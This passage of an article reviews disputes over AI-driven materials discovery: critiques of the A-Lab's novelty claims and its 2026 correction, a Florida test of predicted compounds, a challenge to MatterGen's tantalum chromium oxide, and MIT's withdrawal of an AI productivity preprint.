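For other compounds, the data fit both possibilities. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering adds no peaks and hardly changes the existing ones. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, it would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound here because it is the simpler explanation. That is a sensible default when someone else is claiming a discovery, but it does not prove the ordered compound was absent.

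The critics also had poorer data than the A-Lab team. Without the original measurements, they digitised the plots in the paper's supplementary information. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measured intensities, so they reconstructed the values by adding the plotted difference curve to the calculated one. They also had to estimate the peak shapes because they lacked the instrument's settings. They did not claim their fits were definitive and did not refine alternatives for all 43 compounds. They believed the A-Lab team was responsible for proving its claims.

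Palgrave and his co-authors accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three of its targets as predicted: CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. Only the data for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate whose yield the algorithm had improved, convinced them. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, too late to be in the copy of the ICSD that DeepMind used to train GNoME. The phosphate is a mineral called crocobelonite, which geologists described in 2023. Counting these three gives a success rate of 3 out of 58, or 5 per cent, but the rate falls to zero if a new material must be absent from the earlier literature, as chemists normally require.

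The critics' conclusion that the A-Lab discovered nothing is somewhat stronger than their detailed findings support. For three calcium phosphates, they say only that the data cannot show whether calcium entered the crystal. They also concede that Mn₂VPO₇, a mixed phosphate and vanadate of manganese, does not seem to be in the literature, but object that the A-Lab team gave no evidence of having made it. The critique is therefore better evidence that the team had not proved its discoveries than that every powder was a known material.

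### Ceder's defence

Ceder's answer about the purpose of the project is a good reply only to the complaint about untidy fits. The refinement was also the A-Lab's main evidence that a target had formed, and the A-Lab used the result to decide whether to keep trying recipes. A false identification could therefore end the search for a compound it had not made. In a further line quoted in Chemistry World, the team said "A human in the loop is still required", which concedes much of what Palgrave was asking for.

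In 2025 Ceder told *Nature* that the A-Lab had made the compounds it claimed, and that researchers usually count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this view in their paper. They wrote that cation order affects magnetism, catalysis and the movement of charge, so predicting an ordered crystal is not the same as predicting a disordered one.

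Ceder's standard also weakens the claim of novelty. If a disordered product counts as the predicted compound, so does a disordered compound someone made in the 1980s, and the A-Lab was not the first to make the predicted compound. The A-Lab could still deserve credit for devising recipes for compounds on which its algorithms had no synthesis data, but that would be a different achievement from making the "novel materials" of the paper's title.

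### What Palgrave expects of AI

Leeman and colleagues called many aspects of the A-Lab impressive. Robots had taken over laborious steps, AI had proposed reasonable recipes from the literature, and the system had completed a full cycle of synthesis and analysis without human intervention. Latturner also thought the approach "worthy of high-level publication".

Palgrave told Chemistry World that he expected AI to have a big impact in probably every field, including solid-state chemistry. He objected to the feeling that it "has to change everything right now" and thought progress would take longer in more technical fields. He told VentureBeat that "some level of human verification is still needed."

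Leeman and colleagues are cautious about automating the analysis because a program can calculate how well a model fits a pattern, but the importance of a misfit depends on the question. A small missing peak may barely change the overall score and still refute a claim of cation order, while an unexplained peak of the same size from a minor impurity may hardly matter. They argue that an autonomous laboratory must be able to take this into account when comparing rival models, as an expert does. They also want those who predict materials to consider disorder explicitly, and they point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people still have to analyse every sample.

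## What became of the claims he questioned

### The A-Lab correction

In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues to their 2023 A-Lab paper. They gave up the claim that the compounds were new to science but maintained that the A-Lab had made most of them. They changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and replaced "discovery" with "synthesis" in several places. The paper now gives the A-Lab's rate as more than two "additional" materials a day, instead of more than two "new" ones. A summary line on PubMed Central's copy still refers to the A-Lab's "41 novel compounds".

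According to the correction, the original claims of novelty could be misinterpreted. The team had meant that the materials were new to its prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". In the corrected text, a target is new if it was not in the data used to train the recipe-writing algorithms.

This explanation only partly fits the 2023 text. Szymanski and colleagues described the targets as new to the lab in this sense, but they also wrote that they had checked each candidate's novelty against several experimental sources and believed 52 of the 58 had not been reported before. The corrected article drops this claim about the chemical literature.

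In a table in the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 38 of the 42 targets they had at some point reported making. The 42 include two that needed human help. Among the earlier reports are those from 1985 and 1986 on lead-antimony oxides, which Palgrave and his co-authors had pointed out. The four targets without earlier reports are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, though the team thinks the first probably belongs to a known family of phosphates.

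By contrast, the team found no earlier report for nine of the 15 targets that nobody obtained. The A-Lab team therefore made at most 4 of the 13 targets without a known precedent (31 per cent), but up to 38 of the other 44 (86 per cent). The comparison is rough because the numbers are small, some of the earlier reports describe slightly different compositions, and the team may have searched harder for compounds whose novelty critics had challenged. Even so, the A-Lab's overall success rate is probably a poor guide to how it would do with compounds that nobody has made.

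### Which identifications the team upheld

The correction also lowered the success rate. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. This left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. Team members then refined all the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work after publication. The re-analysis upheld 36 of the 40 successes and left the other four inconclusive, because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases.

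| | 2023 article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made by the A-Lab | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate with the two made with human help | 74% | 67% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The 36 upheld compounds are not the same 36 as in the critique by Leeman and colleagues, whose set included the two made with human help.

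In the re-analysis, the team looked for known phases that could explain each pattern and compared their fits with the target's. They also used cell lengths to estimate the composition of suspected solid solutions. Palgrave and his co-authors had asked for this kind of analysis. Szymanski and colleagues report that, in all 36 cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. They add that many samples contained prominent by-products, probably because four hours in the furnace was too short for the reactions to finish.

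The result depends heavily on what counts as the target. In the corrected article, either the predicted ordered structure or a partly disordered version of it counts. For many of the compounds, the disordered version is the known material that the critics had proposed as the alternative.

The supplement still records, for example, that regrinding and reheating produced the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ as a pure phase. It cites, as an earlier report, a 1992 study of the solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which included this composition. The two sides now disagree mainly about whether the solid solution should count as the predicted compound.

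The team accepts disordered products because the databases represent every compound as ordered. Accepting them is fair when judging whether a robot can find a recipe for a given composition, but too lenient when judging whether a predicted crystal structure was right.

The correction largely vindicates Palgrave on novelty. The identifications are harder to judge because the critique predates the correction by almost two years and so doesn't address the new refinements. The corrected article concedes that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively, but calls it generally reliable for the main phase. It also recommends adding techniques such as electron microscopy.

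### A stricter test in Florida

In November 2026, a team at the University of Florida reported a test of predicted compounds in which Palgrave was not involved. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) defined success more narrowly, counting a prediction only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They cited Leeman and colleagues for the view that a disordered product is a different material.

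The team chose 34 three-element compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in the Materials Project and two similar databases, the Open Quantum Materials Database and Alexandria. The researchers melted pieces of the elements together with an electric arc under argon, turning and remelting each sample several times. They then held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into order.

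Eight of the 34 formed an ordered or mostly ordered structure at the intended composition. Ten gave a disordered relative of the predicted structure and one gave another solid solution. Eleven separated into mixtures of other phases, and the team could not identify the products of the remaining four.

Not all of the eight met the team's own standard for success. Chemists had already made YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi. A 1974 study had listed YCoSi₃ without giving its structure, and the structure that formed was not the predicted one. In YAl₃Cu₂, aluminium and copper mostly occupied their predicted positions, but the structure type was already known for the same three elements in other proportions. Only 3 of the 34, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were clearly new compounds.

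The team had tried to exclude known compounds beforehand and found the papers on these three only in a later, more thorough search. YSnCu was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the same label the A-Lab team had relied on. A careful group can evidently make this mistake, which makes the A-Lab's errors over novelty easier to understand and shows why a database label cannot replace a literature search.

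Diffraction could rule out the predicted order in only some of the products counted as disordered. In Hf₂MoIr, an alloy of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, that order should produce a peak at 23.6°. Di Gianluca and colleagues found no such peak, even after a week at 1,000 °C, so molybdenum and iridium had not ordered as predicted. The same test could not settle the question for two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, so the extra peaks would have at most 0.04 per cent of the intensity of the strongest one. A third alloy, Al₂MnAu₆, fitted the ordered and disordered models equally well. The team counted all three as disordered but acknowledged that each could have the predicted structure.

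### Choosing better targets

Recognising disorder-prone targets before making them would save chemists a good deal of work. The Florida team used a neural network that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave 14 of the targets a probability above one half. None of the 14 was shown to have formed as predicted, although they include the three ambiguous alloys.

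The most successful group of targets met three conditions. The network predicted a probability of disorder below 0.2. The Open Quantum Materials Database listed the compound as more stable than any mixture of competing phases. And a calculation of the crystal's vibrations showed that at least one of its predicted low-energy structures would not spontaneously distort into another. Of the eleven targets that met all three conditions, eight formed, in the looser sense that includes known compounds and other ordered structures, while none of the remaining 23 did.

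This looks like a very good filter, but the team devised it after seeing which compounds formed, so it may do less well on new targets. The network also learned from compounds already made, so it may be less reliable for unfamiliar chemistry. The calculated energies are another weak point. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one of the databases, 14 are stable according to one and unstable according to another.

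The Florida results do not apply directly to the A-Lab. Its targets were mostly oxides and phosphates, which it made by heating powders, while the Florida targets were mostly metallic compounds. Arc-melted samples also cool quickly, which can preserve disorder that would disappear if they cooled more slowly.

Predictions do not always fail this often. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe earlier work by Gautier and colleagues, who tried to make 16 predicted compounds and obtained 15 in the predicted ordered structure, at compositions nobody had reported. Gautier's team kept to one well-understood family of compounds, which contain three elements in equal proportions and have 18 outer electrons per formula unit. They also chose compounds with calculated energies far below those of competing phases. For the six they obtained as pure phases, the gap was at least 0.13 eV per atom, about five times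 the median for the eight compounds that formed in Florida.

Other groups were much less successful. One attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Another investigated six sets of elements predicted to form new oxides and found new compounds in only one set, none of which were the predicted ones. The range from 0 to 15 successes suggests that the choice of targets matters a great deal and that no single success rate describes computed predictions.

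### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

A similar dispute followed the release of MatterGen, an AI model that Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft presented in January 2025. MatterGen generates crystal structures directly, and users can tune it for particular properties. To demonstrate it, the researchers made one of the compounds it predicted, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. The predicted structure was ordered, but they reported that the product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal positions in a ratio of one to two.

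In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, disputed that the compound was new and that its reported composition was correct. Juelsholt compared it with a disordered oxide, first reported in 1971, that contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Both have the rutile structure, as does one form of titanium dioxide. Their unit cells differ by less than 0.1 per cent along one axis and 0.6 per cent along the other. After a quarter-turn of one crystal, the published oxygen positions also agree within the measurement uncertainty.

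The older oxide was in the reference set the Microsoft team used to check whether predictions were new, and the training data included three ordered versions of it. But its formula is different from TaCr₂O₆, so whether TaCr₂O₆ is new depends partly on whether a different ratio of metals in a known solid solution counts as a new material.

Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported this exact ratio. He argues that a new composition matters only if it opens up unexplored chemistry or has especially useful properties, and he finds neither here. Chemists had already mapped the tantalum-chromium oxides. MatterGen's compound was meant to be very hard to compress, but the Microsoft team measured a bulk modulus (resistance to uniform compression) of 169 gigapascals, lower than the older oxide's 181.

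His second objection concerns the Rietveld refinement. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, and a refinement includes a parameter for how far they move from their average positions. In the Microsoft team's fit, this parameter was zero, which is physically impossible. The error can distort the calculated proportions of the metals, because the parameter and the proportions affect the calculated pattern in similar ways.

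When Juelsholt refitted the data, he estimated that tantalum made up 43 per cent of the metal atoms in the main phase, compared with the 33 per cent the Microsoft team had reported. He also found more leftover chromium oxide, 10 per cent of the powder by weight rather than 2 per cent. His fit was better and used plausible atomic vibrations, but it needed a correction for an instrument whose settings he did not know. He concedes that his composition could be wrong too and suggests measuring the sample again.

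The overall ratio of chromium to tantalum does not show which analysis is right. For the two phases combined, Juelsholt's figures imply about 1.8 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, and the Microsoft team's imply about 2.1. Both are reasonably close to 2, the ratio a recipe for TaCr₂O₆ should start with.

Juelsholt's case that the product belongs to a known solid solution is strong whichever composition is right, but his evidence about MatterGen as a whole is much weaker. Among its other publicly available predictions, the only previously reported compounds he found were some iron-based oxides. The Microsoft researchers had acknowledged that these were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals, and had discussed the general problem of disorder in their paper. Still, TaCr₂O₆ was the material they showcased experimentally, and human experts did not catch the match or the impossible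 parameter before publication. Juelsholt partly blames peer review and argues that people need to check every prediction for novelty, which would take away much of the speed that makes such models attractive.

### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

Palgrave also raised the problem of novelty in response to an economics paper. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described the introduction of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's article *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint claimed that teams using the tool produced 44 per cent more materials, and also claimed increases of 39 per cent in patents and 17 per cent in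 product innovations.

In a thread that month, Palgrave questioned how the preprint measured the novelty of the materials and how it verified what the laboratory had made. Both questions matter to the figure of 44 per cent, because a laboratory could raise its count by recording ten compositions of one solid solution as ten materials, or by assuming that every powder was the intended compound. Careful statistics would not correct either mistake, because the error would already be in the data.

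MIT disowned the preprint on 16 May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had conducted a confidential internal review after people raised concerns about the integrity of the research. It concluded that the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse". MIT asked the preprint server to withdraw the paper and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it.

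Palgrave had not alleged that anyone fabricated the data, and he should not get credit for detecting the problem that led MIT to act. His questions would have mattered even if the data had been genuine. MIT's decision does not show whether he was right about how the paper measured novelty, because untrustworthy data would have been reason enough to remove the paper, however well it defined a new material.
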